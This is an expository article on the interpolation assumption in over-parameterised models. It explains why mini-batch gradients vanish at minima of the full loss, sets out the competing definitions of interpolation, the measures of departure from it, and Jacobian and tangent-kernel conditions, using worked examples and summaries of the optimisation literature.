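# The interpolation assumption in over-parameterised models: when mini-batch gradients vanish at the minima of the full loss

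## Training on mini-batches and the noise that remains at a minimum

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its parameters to minimise its average error over a set of examples. The interpolation assumption holds if the parameters that minimise this average also minimise the error on every single example. Nearly all large models learn from small random batches of examples, and normally the batches keep moving the parameters even at the setting that is best on average. Under the interpolation assumption, no batch moves the parameters away from that setting, and training can run faster than the general theory allows. The idea is old in numerical mathematics, but interest in it grew when researchers noticed that neural networks with far more parameters than training examples often fit their training data almost perfectly.

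### Losses, gradients and batches

Write w for the list of all the parameters of a model, and let the training set have n examples. For each example i there is a sample loss f_i(w), a number that measures how badly the model with parameters w does on that example. In regression it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the right answer. The full loss is the average of the sample losses,

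f(w) = (1/n) · [f_1(w) + f_2(w) + … + f_n(w)],

and training looks for a w that makes it small.

The gradient ∇f(w) is the vector of slopes of f with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Full gradient descent repeatedly computes this vector and moves w a little way in the opposite direction. The step size α > 0, which practitioners usually call the learning rate, sets how far w moves. The drawback is that each step requires n sample gradients, and n may be in the millions.

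Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, uses a small random sample instead. At each step it picks a mini-batch B of m examples and updates

w ← w − α · (1/m) · Σ ∇f_i(w), with the sum over the examples i in B.

The average on the right is the gradient of the mini-batch loss, the mean of the sample losses in the batch. It is an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, so its expected value over random batches is ∇f(w). The estimate from any one batch can still be far from ∇f(w).

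Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, give a simple reason to accept the error in mini-batch gradients. Suppose a training set consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Full gradient descent then needs ten times the computation to take the same step, while SGD needs no more than before and behaves the same way. Real data seldom repeat exactly, but large datasets contain a lot of near-repetition. When Bottou and colleagues trained a classifier on news stories, SGD with a constant step size at first made much faster progress than a method that used the whole dataset at every step. SGD slowed drastically after one or two passes through the data, and they note that the full-data method would overtake it after enough passes.

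### Why the steps do not die out

That slowdown comes from what happens near a minimum. At a minimiser w* of the full loss, the full gradient is zero, so the sample gradients add up to zero, but the individual sample gradients need not be zero.

In a toy case with a single parameter w, two examples have sample losses f_1(w) = ½(w − 1)² and f_2(w) = ½(w + 1)². The full loss is ½w² + ½, with its minimum at w = 0, where the two sample gradients are −1 and +1 and cancel. SGD with a batch of one uses only one of these gradients at each step, so from the exact minimum it jumps to +α or −α, where α is the step size. With a constant step size of 0.1, w eventually fluctuates around zero at a typical distance of about 0.23. With a step size of 0.01, the distance is still about 0.07, and w takes roughly ten times as long to get close to zero.

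If the second loss is instead (w − 1)², the two losses differ in steepness, but both have their minimum at w = 1. Both gradients vanish there, so this is a simple case of interpolation. For any α below 1, every step brings w closer to 1, whichever example is drawn, and the distance shrinks geometrically.

Bottou and colleagues adapt a larger version of the first example from Bertsekas, with many quadratic losses whose minima are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left of −1, every sample's gradient step moves w to the right, so SGD makes fast progress. The interval contains what they call a "region of confusion", where a step may well go the wrong way.

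The gradient noise at the minimum, σ² below, measures the size of the effect. It is the average squared length of the sample gradients at w*, which is 1 in the first toy case and 0 in the second. Schmidt (2022) shows in the lecture slides *SGD with Constant Step Sizes, Growing Batches, and Over-Parameterization* that a batch of m independent draws divides the noise by m. Nonzero noise reaches zero only when the batch is the entire training set.

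### Shrinking steps and the classical rates

How fast SGD converges depends on the shape of the loss f, and four properties come up throughout the theory. We write f* for the smallest value of f.

- A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance that w moves; L_max is the largest such constant among the sample losses.
- A loss is convex if its graph never dips below any of its tangent planes, which makes every stationary point (a point of zero gradient) a global minimum.
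- A loss is μ-strongly convex if, at distance d from any point of contact, it lies at least ½μd² above the tangent plane, so that it curves upwards in every direction and has exactly one minimiser.
- A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality if ‖∇f(w)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(w) − f*) for all w, meaning that the slope can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum.

Strong convexity implies the PL inequality, but the converse is false. *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) gives x² + 3 sin²(x) as a function that satisfies the inequality without being convex. The inequality also allows many minimisers, as in a linear regression with more parameters than examples. However, it requires every stationary point to be a global minimum. Karimi and colleagues point out that typical deep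 networks have stationary points that are not global minima, so for networks the inequality can at best hold in some region.

The reason for shrinking the step size shows up in one line of algebra. Take SGD with a batch of one and expand the squared distance to w* after a step from w:

E‖w_new − w*‖² = ‖w − w*‖² − 2α⟨∇f(w), w − w*⟩ + α² · E‖∇f_i(w)‖².

Here E is the average over the random choice of example. The middle term is the progress, and it fades to nothing as w approaches w*. The last term is the price of the randomness, and near w* it tends to α²σ². Sufficiently close to the minimum the price exceeds the progress. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, turn this into a bound for convex sample losses and a strongly convex full loss. After k steps of constant size α, with α below 1/(2L_max), the expected squared distance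 to w* is at most

(1 − αμ)^k · ‖w_0 − w*‖² + 2ασ²/μ.

The first part decays geometrically, but the second does not decay. For a fixed batch size, the only way to reduce the second part is to lower α, which makes the first part decay more slowly.

The classical recipe reduces the step size as training goes on. Robbins and Monro, who founded this line of methods in 1951, required that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. The first requirement lets w travel as far as it needs to, and the second keeps the accumulated noise bounded. For strongly convex losses, steps proportional to 1/k meet both requirements and reduce the expected excess loss at the rate 1/k. Bottou and colleagues explain this rate by considering what happens when training stalls and the step size is then halved. The excess loss that training can reach also halves, but reaching it takes twice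 as many steps, so the excess loss falls in proportion to 1/k.

For losses that are only convex, the best compromise is a step size proportional to 1/√k. The error then falls like 1/√k, with an extra logarithmic factor unless the number of steps is fixed in advance. Schmidt and Le Roux (2013) compare these rates with those of full gradient descent in *Fast Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Strong Growth Condition*. Full gradient descent can keep its step size constant because its gradient vanishes at the minimum. Karimi and colleagues cover losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition.

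| Full loss | Full gradient descent, constant step | SGD, shrinking step |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | 1/k | 1/√k |
| Strongly convex, or PL | ρ^k for some ρ < 1 | 1/k |

Optimisation researchers call the ρ^k rate linear or exponential convergence. Leaving constants aside, reaching an error of one millionth takes about a million steps at the rate 1/k, a trillion at the rate 1/√k, and fewer than 1,400 at the rate ρ^k with ρ = 0.99.

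The table compares numbers of steps, but the steps differ in how much computation they need. On a million examples, 1,400 steps of full gradient descent use 1.4 billion sample gradients, while SGD needs on the order of a million for the same strongly convex problem. This is why SGD became the preferred method for large-scale learning despite its slower convergence rate.

Shrinking the steps also has a practical drawback, because the 1/k schedule depends on a good estimate of μ. Bottou and colleagues cite a one-parameter quadratic on which an overestimate of μ leaves w more than 0.01 away from the solution after a billion steps. In Schmidt's demonstration, steps ten times too small barely make progress, and steps ten times too large diverge. Another option is to keep the step size constant and let the batch grow, but each step then takes more and more computation. A third is variance reduction,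 in which stored information is used to correct each sample gradient. *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (Vaswani, Bach and Schmidt, 2019) reports that variance reduction methods need either extra bookkeeping or an occasional full gradient, and that both are awkward for complex models on large datasets.

All of these techniques exist to deal with σ². A model is over-parameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, which usually means many more parameters than examples. Garrigos and Gower note that in linear regression this generally happens once the parameters outnumber the examples, since a linear system with more unknowns than equations generally has a solution. With squared loss, every sample gradient is zero at an exact fit, so σ² is also zero.

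### Where the idea of a shared minimum came from

The perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's linear classifier of the 1950s, already behaved this way. It changes its weights only when it misclassifies an example. The early convergence proof assumed that some hyperplane separates the two classes. Vaswani and colleagues observe that this amounts to assuming the model can fit the whole dataset without errors. Once the perceptron has found such a hyperplane, no example produces a correction, so the algorithm stops even if its step size stays constant.

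Stefan Kaczmarz's method for systems of linear equations is older, from 1937, and closer to modern SGD. Each equation ⟨a_i, x⟩ = b_i describes a hyperplane. The method takes the equations in turn and projects the current guess onto the hyperplane of each:

x ← x + (b_i − ⟨a_i, x⟩) / ‖a_i‖² · a_i.

Each Kaczmarz projection is an SGD step on the squared error of one equation, with step size 1/‖a_i‖². If the system has a solution, all the hyperplanes pass through it, and by Pythagoras no projection can increase the distance to it. Kaczmarz ended his paper by calling the convergence "completely obvious from a geometric perspective". *Randomized Kaczmarz Converges Along Small Singular Vectors* (2020) quotes this remark and adds that the speed of convergence is less obvious. The method was used in the first medical scanner, but for decades nobody had a usable estimate of its convergence rate. One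 difficulty was that the rate depends on the order of the equations, while the standard measures of how hard a linear system is to solve do not.

In 2009 Strohmer and Vershynin, in *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*, avoided this by picking equations at random, each with probability proportional to ‖a_i‖². Each step then multiplies the expected squared error by at most 1 − 1/κ², where κ is a condition number that measures how close the system is to having no unique solution. The number of equations does not appear in this bound. Their proof covers only consistent systems, in which a single x satisfies every equation.

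Moulines and Bach reached the same conclusion separately for SGD in 2011, when they proved that it converges exponentially on strongly convex problems if one point minimises all the sample losses. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent, Weighted Sampling, and the Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm* (2013), Needell, Srebro and Ward then connected the two lines of work by showing that randomised Kaczmarz is SGD on a reweighted least-squares problem. Their bound has the same two parts as the one above, and the part that does not decay is proportional to σ².

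Schmidt and Le Roux started from a different condition, which Solodov and Tseng had used in 1998 for methods that go through the examples in a fixed cycle. It requires that, at every w, the longest sample gradient is at most a constant B times as long as the full gradient. Every sample gradient must therefore be zero wherever the full gradient is zero. Under this growth condition, SGD with a small constant step size matches the middle column of the table, up to constants. Schmidt and Le Roux wrote that the condition "is not satisfied in most applications". Cevher and Vũ (2017), in *On the linear convergence of the stochastic gradient method with constant step-size*, agreed that it is very strong and showed that it is necessary for linear convergence with a constant step size. The sample gradients have to vanish at w* because, if one of them doesn't, SGD that reaches w* will eventually step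 away from it.

Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) argued in *The Power of Interpolation* that a shared minimum, until then mostly treated as a favourable special case, is close to the normal case in modern machine learning. Deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and practitioners train them until the training loss is near zero, sometimes adding regularisation only afterwards. Ma and colleagues used this to explain why SGD with small batches does so much better in practice than the classical rates suggest. They also worked out how the speed depends on batch size, which the earlier exponential bounds had left open. Schmidt also came to see the condition as more common. In his 2022 slides, he gives many state-of-the-art vision models as examples of over-parameterisation and suggests that it partly explains the success of constant step sizes. He also considers models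 whose training error can be small but not exactly zero. For those, some σ² remains, and SGD with a constant step size quickly reaches a neighbourhood of the minimum whose size is proportional to ασ².

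## What the condition says and why it makes mini-batch gradients vanish

The history above includes conditions on the losses, such as the shared minimiser of Moulines and Bach, and conditions on the gradients, such as the one Schmidt and Le Roux used. Both are now called interpolation. The word comes from curve fitting, where an interpolating curve passes exactly through the data points. Garrigos and Gower illustrate the condition with linear regression, where it holds if some hyperplane passes through every data point.

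### From zero training loss to zero gradients

Suppose that every sample loss is differentiable and never negative, as squared error is, and that some parameter setting w* brings the full loss to zero. Then

0 = f(w*) = (1/n) · [f_1(w*) + f_2(w*) + … + f_n(w*)].

Non-negative numbers can add up to zero only if each is zero, so f_i(w*) = 0 for every example i. Since no sample loss can go below zero, w* minimises each f_i. The gradient of a differentiable function is zero at a minimiser, because otherwise a small enough step against the gradient would reach a lower value. So ∇f_i(w*) = 0 for every i. A mini-batch gradient at w* is an average of these zero vectors and is therefore also zero, so SGD that reaches w* stays there, whatever the step size or choice of examples.

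The proof does not require convexity or any particular number of parameters. Over-parameterisation matters only because it makes it plausible that a w* with zero loss exists.

Ma and colleagues point out that the sample losses need not be zero at w*, as long as w* minimises each of them. Subtracting the constant f_i(w*) from each f_i changes no gradient, and the shifted losses are non-negative and equal to zero at w*.

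If one minimiser of the full loss also minimises every sample loss, then all of them do. Let w* minimise every sample loss, and let w′ be any other minimiser of the full loss. The differences f_i(w′) − f_i(w*) are non-negative and average to zero, so each is zero, and w′ also minimises every sample loss. This matters for over-parameterised models because their minimisers usually form a surface, and training may end anywhere on it. The sample gradients vanish at every point of that surface.

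Under interpolation, mini-batch gradients still vanish at the minima of the full loss when examples are sampled unevenly, because a weighted sum of zero vectors is zero. In *SGD*, Gower, Loizou and colleagues (2019) analyse a general version of the algorithm in which each example's gradient is multiplied by a random weight that averages one. This version covers ordinary mini-batches and also schemes that pick some examples more often and scale their gradients down to compensate.

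Conversely, if every batch of m different examples has zero gradient at some point, for even one batch size m < n, then every sample gradient is zero at that point. Two batches that differ only in one example, i in one and j in the other, have gradients that differ by (∇f_i − ∇f_j)/m. This difference must be zero, so all sample gradients are equal. They also add up to zero, since the full gradient is the average of the batch gradients, so each of them is zero.

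A small regression shows what separates a model that meets the condition from one that does not. Two examples both have the input 1, and their targets are 1 and 3. A model with a single parameter w predicts w for both. With half the squared error as the loss,

f_1(w) = ½(w − 1)² and f_2(w) = ½(w − 3)².

This is the first toy case from the previous section, shifted two units to the right. The minimum is now at w = 2, the average of the targets, where the sample gradients are again +1 and −1.

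With a second feature that distinguishes the examples, the inputs become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the model has two parameters (a, b). It predicts a for the first example and a + b for the second. The parameters (1, 2) therefore fit the same targets, 1 and 3, exactly, which was impossible with one feature. For each example, the gradient of half the squared error is the prediction error times the input vector. Both errors are zero, so both gradients are zero.

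### Three definitions under one name

The proof starts from a point that minimises every sample loss. Many papers start from a zero gradient instead, and for non-convex losses that is a different assumption. Mishkin (2020), in *Interpolation, growth conditions, and stochastic gradient descent*, set out the definitions side by side:

- Minimiser interpolation: every minimiser of the full loss also minimises every sample loss.
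- Stationary-point interpolation: every stationary point of the full loss is a stationary point of every sample loss.
- Mixed interpolation: every minimiser of the full loss is a stationary point of every sample loss.

Mishkin notes that authors use all three without distinguishing them. Vaswani and colleagues, for example, describe interpolation as fitting the training data completely, which is the minimiser version. In their formal statement, they then treat "minimised at w*" and "zero gradient at w*" as equivalent and conclude that the sample gradients are zero. This is harmless for convex losses, but the paper also covers non-convex ones.

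Mishkin also states the definitions for any source of random losses and gradients, so they cover a stream of fresh data as well as a fixed training set. The condition must then hold for every random draw, except for a set with probability zero.

Minimiser interpolation implies mixed interpolation, because a differentiable function has zero gradient at its minimum. Stationary-point interpolation also implies mixed interpolation, because a minimiser of the full loss is one of its stationary points. No other implication holds in general, by Mishkin's lemma. Two one-parameter examples show how the definitions differ.

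In the first, take

f_1(w) = ½w² and f_2(w) = ½w²(w − 3)².

Both losses are non-negative and equal zero at w = 0, so minimiser interpolation holds. The full loss is ¼w²(w² − 6w + 10), with derivative ½w(w − 2)(2w − 5). Its stationary points are the global minimum at 0, a local maximum at 2 and a local minimum at 2.5. At w = 2.5 the gradients of f_1 and f_2 are +2.5 and −2.5, so they sum to zero although neither is zero. The full loss there is about 1.95, well above its minimum of zero.

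Full gradient descent that starts to the right of 2 and takes small steps therefore converges to 2.5. SGD with a batch size of one cannot stay there, because its next step takes it to 2.5 − 2.5α or 2.5 + 2.5α. It does stay at w = 0, where both examples have zero gradient. So even when a model can fit all its data, the full loss may have other stationary points where the mini-batch gradients are nonzero but cancel.

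For the opposite case, take

f_1(w) = 2w²/(1 + w²) and f_2(w) = 1/(1 + w²).

Here, away from w = 0, the two gradients point in opposite directions, but they cannot cancel because that of f_1 is twice as long. The only stationary point of the full loss is therefore w = 0, where both gradients are zero, so stationary-point interpolation and mixed interpolation both hold. But f_2 has its maximum at w = 0, so SGD that arrives there stays even though the loss on the second example is as high as it can be. Vanishing mini-batch gradients alone therefore do not prove that the model has fitted the data.

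The definitions agree if the losses have no misleading stationary points. An invex function is one whose every stationary point is a global minimum, and Mishkin's lemma makes the three versions equivalent when the full loss and every sample loss are invex. The two assumptions do different work:

- If the sample losses are invex, a zero sample gradient means that the sample loss is at its minimum, so mixed interpolation implies minimiser interpolation.
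- If the full loss is invex, each of its stationary points is a minimiser, so mixed interpolation implies stationary-point interpolation.

In the first example above, the full loss is not invex. In the second, the full loss is invex but f_2 is not.

Convex functions are invex, and so are functions that satisfy the PL inequality. Nishioka (2025), in *Revisiting Invex Functions*, gives the usual formal definition: f is invex if there is some vector-valued function η, the kernel, with

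f(u) − f(w) ≥ ⟨∇f(w), η(w, u)⟩ for all w and u.

For a convex function, we can take η(w, u) = u − w, and the inequality then means that the graph lies on or above its tangent planes. If ∇f(w) = 0, the right-hand side is zero, so f(u) ≥ f(w) for every u, whatever the kernel η is.

The full loss needs a separate assumption because a sum of invex functions need not be invex. In Nishioka's example, f_1(u, v) = u − v² and f_2(u, v) = −u. Neither function has a stationary point, so both are trivially invex. Their sum is −v², which has a line of stationary points at v = 0, all of them maxima. A sum of invex functions is invex if all the terms share a kernel. Convex functions always do, so readers of the convex literature seldom need to ask which definition a paper uses.

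Deep networks typically have stationary points that are not global minima, so a network that reaches zero training loss has minimiser interpolation, and hence the mixed version, but not necessarily stationary-point interpolation. Proving the stationary-point version takes a further argument, such as a rank condition on the model's gradients that stops them from cancelling. The choice of version also affects which theorems apply. For instance, the strong growth condition implies the stationary-point version, while its weak form implies only the mixed one.

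### Nearly zero loss and nearly zero gradients

Real training runs stop at a small but nonzero loss. A quantitative form of the proof that mini-batch gradients vanish covers this case if each f_i is smooth with some constant L_i.

Smoothness limits how fast a function can curve upwards. For any two points w and u,

f_i(u) ≤ f_i(w) + ⟨∇f_i(w), u − w⟩ + ½L_i‖u − w‖².

Choose u to be the result of one gradient step of size 1/L_i on this example alone, u = w − ∇f_i(w)/L_i. The middle term becomes −‖∇f_i(w)‖²/L_i and the last becomes ‖∇f_i(w)‖²/(2L_i), which leaves

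f_i(u) ≤ f_i(w) − ‖∇f_i(w)‖²/(2L_i).

But f_i(u) cannot be lower than f_i*, the lowest value (strictly, the infimum) of f_i. Rearranging gives

‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2L_i · (f_i(w) − f_i*).

The term in brackets is the excess loss of example i. If the gradient were too large, a single gradient step would reduce the loss by more than this excess, which is impossible. Garrigos and Gower prove the bound this way, without assuming convexity. The PL inequality is the reverse, bounding the squared gradient norm from below by a multiple of the excess loss.

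For linear regression, the bound holds with equality. With f_i(w) = ½(⟨x_i, w⟩ − y_i)², the gradient is the prediction error times x_i, and the smoothness constant is L_i = ‖x_i‖². In the earlier two-feature model at parameters (0, 0), the errors are −1 and −3, so the sample losses are 0.5 and 4.5. The gradients are (−1, 0) and (−3, −3), with squared lengths 1 and 18. The smoothness constants are 1 and 2, so the bounds are also 2 · 1 · 0.5 = 1 and 2 · 2 · 4.5 = 18.

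For non-negative losses, averaging over the training set yields a statement about the training loss itself:

(1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w)‖² ≤ 2L_max · f(w).

With L_max = 10 and a training loss of 0.0001, the root-mean-square length of the sample gradients is at most about 0.045. This bound is proportional to the square root of the loss, so the loss must be 100 times smaller to make the bound 10 times smaller.

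The guarantee also applies only to the average. A training loss of one millionth on a million examples can come from a loss of 1 on one example and zero on the rest. The gradient of that example may still be as long as √(2L_i), and a random batch of 100 contains it about once in ten thousand steps. Such exceptions are impossible when the training loss is exactly zero.

The other limitation is that the bound needs a finite smoothness constant L_i. The quartic loss ½w²(w − 3)² has none on the whole line, because its curvature grows without limit. Between 0 and 3 its curvature is at most 9 in absolute value, and the bound holds with that value wherever the step to u stays inside the interval. Networks with several layers also lack a finite constant, because the prediction multiplies the weights of successive layers and the squared error therefore grows faster than any quadratic. For them the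 bound holds region by region, with a constant that depends on the current weights.

### Measuring the departure from interpolation

The theory uses two numbers for how far a problem is from interpolation. One is the gradient noise at the minimum from the previous section,

σ² = (1/n) · Σ ‖∇f_i(w*)‖².

The other is the loss gap at the minimum, the lowest value of the full loss minus the average of the lowest values of the sample losses,

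Δ = f* − (1/n) · Σ f_i*.

Δ measures how far the loss on each example is, on average, above its own minimum because all the examples must share one set of parameters. Garrigos and Gower prove that Δ is never negative and is zero exactly when minimiser interpolation holds. As in the earlier argument about averages, Δ is the mean of the non-negative numbers f_i(w*) − f_i*, so it is zero only if they all are.

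The examples so far have these values:

| Sample losses | Definitions that hold | σ² | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½(w − 1)² and ½(w − 3)² | none | 1 | ½ |
| the same targets, two features | all three | 0 | 0 |
| ½w² and ½w²(w − 3)² | minimiser, mixed | 0 | 0 |
| 2w²/(1 + w²) and 1/(1 + w²) | stationary-point, mixed | 0 | ½ |

The last row shows why we need both σ² and Δ. If the sample losses are smooth and convex, σ² is zero exactly when Δ is, and σ² has the same value at every minimiser of the full loss. Without convexity, σ² can differ between minimisers, so Garrigos and Gower take the smallest value, which can be zero even when no example is well fitted.

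Applying the gradient bound from the last subsection to every example at w* and averaging gives σ² ≤ 2L_max · Δ, so a small loss gap implies small gradient noise. In the other direction, Garrigos and Gower show that 2μΔ ≤ σ² if every sample loss is μ-strongly convex. A single example's loss is almost never strongly convex in a model with many parameters, since it is flat in every direction that leaves the prediction unchanged, but their proof only needs the PL inequality for each sample loss. Squared error on one linear example satisfies that inequality with constant ‖x_i‖², so for linear regression σ² and Δ stay within constant factors of each other as long as the inputs are neither very long nor very short.

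Δ is often easier to bound in practice. If no sample loss can be negative, Δ is at most f*, which is at most the training loss at any point reached in training. If we observe a training loss of 0.01, we therefore know that Δ ≤ 0.01 without finding w*. For a linear model with squared error, Δ equals f* if every example can be fitted on its own.

Δ also does not depend on the units of the parameters. If we write w = 10v and train v instead, every gradient becomes ten times as long and σ² grows a hundredfold, but the losses and Δ do not change. L_max also grows a hundredfold, so the bound relating σ² to Δ still holds. Raw values of σ² are therefore of little use for comparing models with different parameterisations.

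Which of the two a convergence theorem contains depends mostly on the proof. The bound for strongly convex losses in the previous section has σ² in the part that does not decay. For a full loss that satisfies the PL inequality, and step sizes α up to μ/(L · L_max), Garrigos and Gower prove instead that the expected excess loss after k steps is at most

(1 − αμ)^k · (f(w_0) − f*) + α · L · L_max · Δ/μ.

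Oikonomou and Loizou (2024), in *Stochastic Polyak Step-Sizes and Momentum*, compare methods that add momentum to SGD by carrying over part of the previous step. For convex losses, the error bound for one method with a constant step size levels off at a value set by the gradient noise, while the bound for their own loss-based step size levels off at a value set by the loss gap. Both values are zero under minimiser interpolation.

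Both measures are weak assumptions compared with those in the older theory. Gower and colleagues note that it was common to assume one upper limit on the average squared length of the random gradients that holds for every w. No strongly convex full loss can satisfy that, because its gradient grows without limit far from the minimum. The gradient noise σ² is measured only at the minimiser and is finite for any finite training set.

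A short calculation shows why the noise is divided by the batch size. The squared length of the average of m sample gradients g_i = ∇f_i(w*) is the sum of m terms ‖g_i‖² and m(m − 1) cross terms ⟨g_i, g_j⟩, divided by m². If the examples are drawn independently with replacement, each cross term has expected value ‖∇f(w*)‖², which is zero. Only the squared terms remain, so the expected squared length is σ²/m. Ma and colleagues use the same expansion at a general w, where the cross terms contribute the full gradient.

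In practice a batch usually contains m different examples. A pair of different examples is then slightly more likely to pull in opposite directions than in the same one, because all the gradients together add up to zero. Each cross term has the expected value −σ²/(n − 1), and the noise becomes

σ_m² = σ² · (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

For a training set of 1,000 examples with σ² = 1, the two ways of drawing give:

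| Batch size m | Repeats allowed | All examples different |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0991 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |

For batches of up to a tenth of the dataset, the difference is negligible. Because the noise is a squared length, the length of a typical mini-batch gradient at the minimum shrinks only like 1/√m, so making it ten times shorter takes a batch a hundred times larger. If σ² = 0, every entry in the table is zero, including the one for a single example.

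## What the model and the data must supply

Whether one parameter setting can fit every example depends on the model, the inputs and the targets. The usual rule of thumb is to check only whether the model has more parameters than there are examples. This rule comes from linear algebra, where it is almost right.

### Counting equations

Suppose a model produces k outputs for each example (here k is not the training step) and the loss is half the squared error. Liu, Zhu and Belkin, in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, treat an exact fit as a system of n·k equations, one for each output on each example, with the p parameters as the unknowns. A classifier trained on a million images to output 1 for the right class and 0 for the other 999 must satisfy a billion equations. With 25 million parameters, it has 25 for each image, which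 is plenty by the rule of thumb. But this is far too few by the equation count, because there are 40 equations for each parameter.

If the n·k outputs depend smoothly on the p parameters, they trace out a surface of at most p dimensions as the parameters vary. When p is smaller than n·k, that surface has zero volume in the space of possible targets, just as a smooth curve has zero area in a plane, so the model can fit almost no list of real-valued targets. This follows from Sard's theorem, which Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2025) use in *Exact Sequence Interpolation with Transformers* to show that no smoothly parameterised model can fit arbitrary real targets with fewer parameters than target numbers.

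Having more parameters than training examples does not guarantee that a model can interpolate the data. A network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 units each and no activation functions or biases has over nine million weights, but it can compute only linear functions of its inputs. With ten input features, it can generally fit only ten targets exactly.

### When sample gradients cannot cancel

For squared loss, a condition on the model's slopes stops the sample gradients from cancelling at a stationary point of the full loss.

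Let r_i be the error on example i, the k outputs minus their targets, and stack all the errors into one vector r of length n·k. Let J be the Jacobian of the outputs, a matrix with one row for each output on each example and one column for each parameter, whose entries are the slopes of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Write J_i for the k rows that belong to example i. The chain rule gives

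∇f_i(w) = J_iᵀ r_i and ∇f(w) = (1/n) · Jᵀ r.

The product Jᵀr is a sum of the rows of J, each multiplied by one error. If J has full row rank, its rows are linearly independent, so this sum is zero only when every error is zero. A stationary point where J has full row rank is therefore an exact fit, and all the sample gradients vanish there. Full row rank requires p to be at least n·k, because at most p vectors with p entries can be linearly independent.

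In the one-feature regression above, with targets 1 and 3, both rows of J are (1), so the errors +1 and −1 at w = 2 cancel. Adding the second feature makes the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are linearly independent, so nonzero errors cannot cancel. The losses ½w² and ½w²(w − 3)² can be treated the same way, as those of a one-parameter model with outputs w and w(w − 3) and both targets equal to zero. At the troublesome point w = 2.5, the rows are 1 and 2 and the errors are 2.5 and −1.25, so the gradients cancel because 1 · 2.5 + 2 · (−1.25) = 0.

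For a linear model J is the same everywhere, so its rank needs checking only once. In a network J changes with w, and its rank can drop at some values of w. A simple example is a model that predicts w_1·w_2·x, trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1. Its Jacobian is (w_2, w_1), which has full row rank everywhere except at the origin. At the origin the gradient is zero although the loss is ½, while every other stationary point fits the example exactly.

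### The tangent kernel and wide networks

Liu and colleagues turn the rank condition into a quantitative one through the matrix K = JJᵀ, which they call the tangent kernel. It has n·k rows and columns, and J has full row rank exactly when the smallest eigenvalue of K, λ, is positive. Then

‖∇f(w)‖² = (1/n²) · rᵀKr ≥ (λ/n²) · ‖r‖² = 2(λ/n) · f(w),

because f(w) = ‖r‖²/(2n). This is the PL inequality with μ = λ/n and a minimum loss of zero. Liu and colleagues leave the factor 1/n out of their loss, so their constant is λ itself.

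Because the right-hand side contains the whole loss, and not only its excess over some unknown minimum, the inequality also shows that a fit exists. Along the path of steepest descent from a starting point w_0, the loss falls by ‖∇f‖ per unit of distance. This rate is at least √(2μf), so √f falls by at least √(μ/2) per unit of distance. The loss must therefore reach zero within a distance of √(2f(w_0)/μ), provided that the inequality holds that far out. In the two-feature regression, K has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2) and λ is about 0.38. From (0, 0), where the loss is 2.5, the bound on the distance is about 5.1, and the actual distance to the fit at (1, 2) is about 2.2. Liu and colleagues prove a version for gradient descent with finite steps, which requires the inequality to hold in a larger ball and also gives exponential convergence.

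λ is zero where the Jacobian, which has n·k rows and p columns, loses full row rank. If p ≥ n·k, this generically happens only on a set with p − n·k + 1 fewer dimensions than parameter space. In the two-parameter model with one equation, the difference is 2, so the set is a single point in the plane. If p equals n·k, the difference is only 1, and the set can form walls that divide the space. Each extra parameter increases the difference by 1. For Jacobians with random Gaussian entries, Liu and colleagues quote a bound on the expected logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K. For a million equations, the bound is 32.6 with a million parameters and 6.4 with two million.

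The bad set does not disappear in real networks, however wide they are. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of tanh units and a bias added to its output. If every weight is zero and the output bias equals the mean of the targets, the hidden units output zero, and a small change to any single weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Each sample's gradient therefore comes only from the bias and equals that sample's error. These errors average to zero, so the point is stationary for the full loss but for almost none of the individual samples.

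Some of the exceptional points are local minima. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proves that arbitrarily wide networks with common smooth activations such as the sigmoid can have local minima with higher loss than the global minimum. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (2018) constructs an example by adding neurons to a tiny network so that all hidden neurons have identical incoming weights. That is a very special configuration, and the 2019 paper does not conclude that wide networks are hard to train. But these examples rule out a general theorem that stationary-point interpolation holds everywhere given enough parameters.

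The theory is more favourable near a random starting point. Liu and colleagues consider networks with L hidden layers, smooth activations and Gaussian initial weights, and study a ball of radius R around those weights. If the output layer is linear, the curvature of the outputs with respect to the weights shrinks like one over the square root of the width. In a wide enough network, J therefore barely changes inside the ball, and λ stays close to its initial value, which is positive unless the data are degenerate. An output function with slope at least ρ multiplies λ by at least ρ², so the result still holds as long as the output units do not saturate.

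The width this proof needs grows in proportion to n · R^(6L+2), so with three hidden layers, doubling the ball's radius multiplies the required width by about a million. Even a width of order n in every hidden layer means about n² weights between two neighbouring layers, which is a trillion for a million examples. Matching the number of parameters to the number of equations for a single output would take only a million. The theorem is best read as proof that the mechanism can work, and it implies little about the networks that people train.

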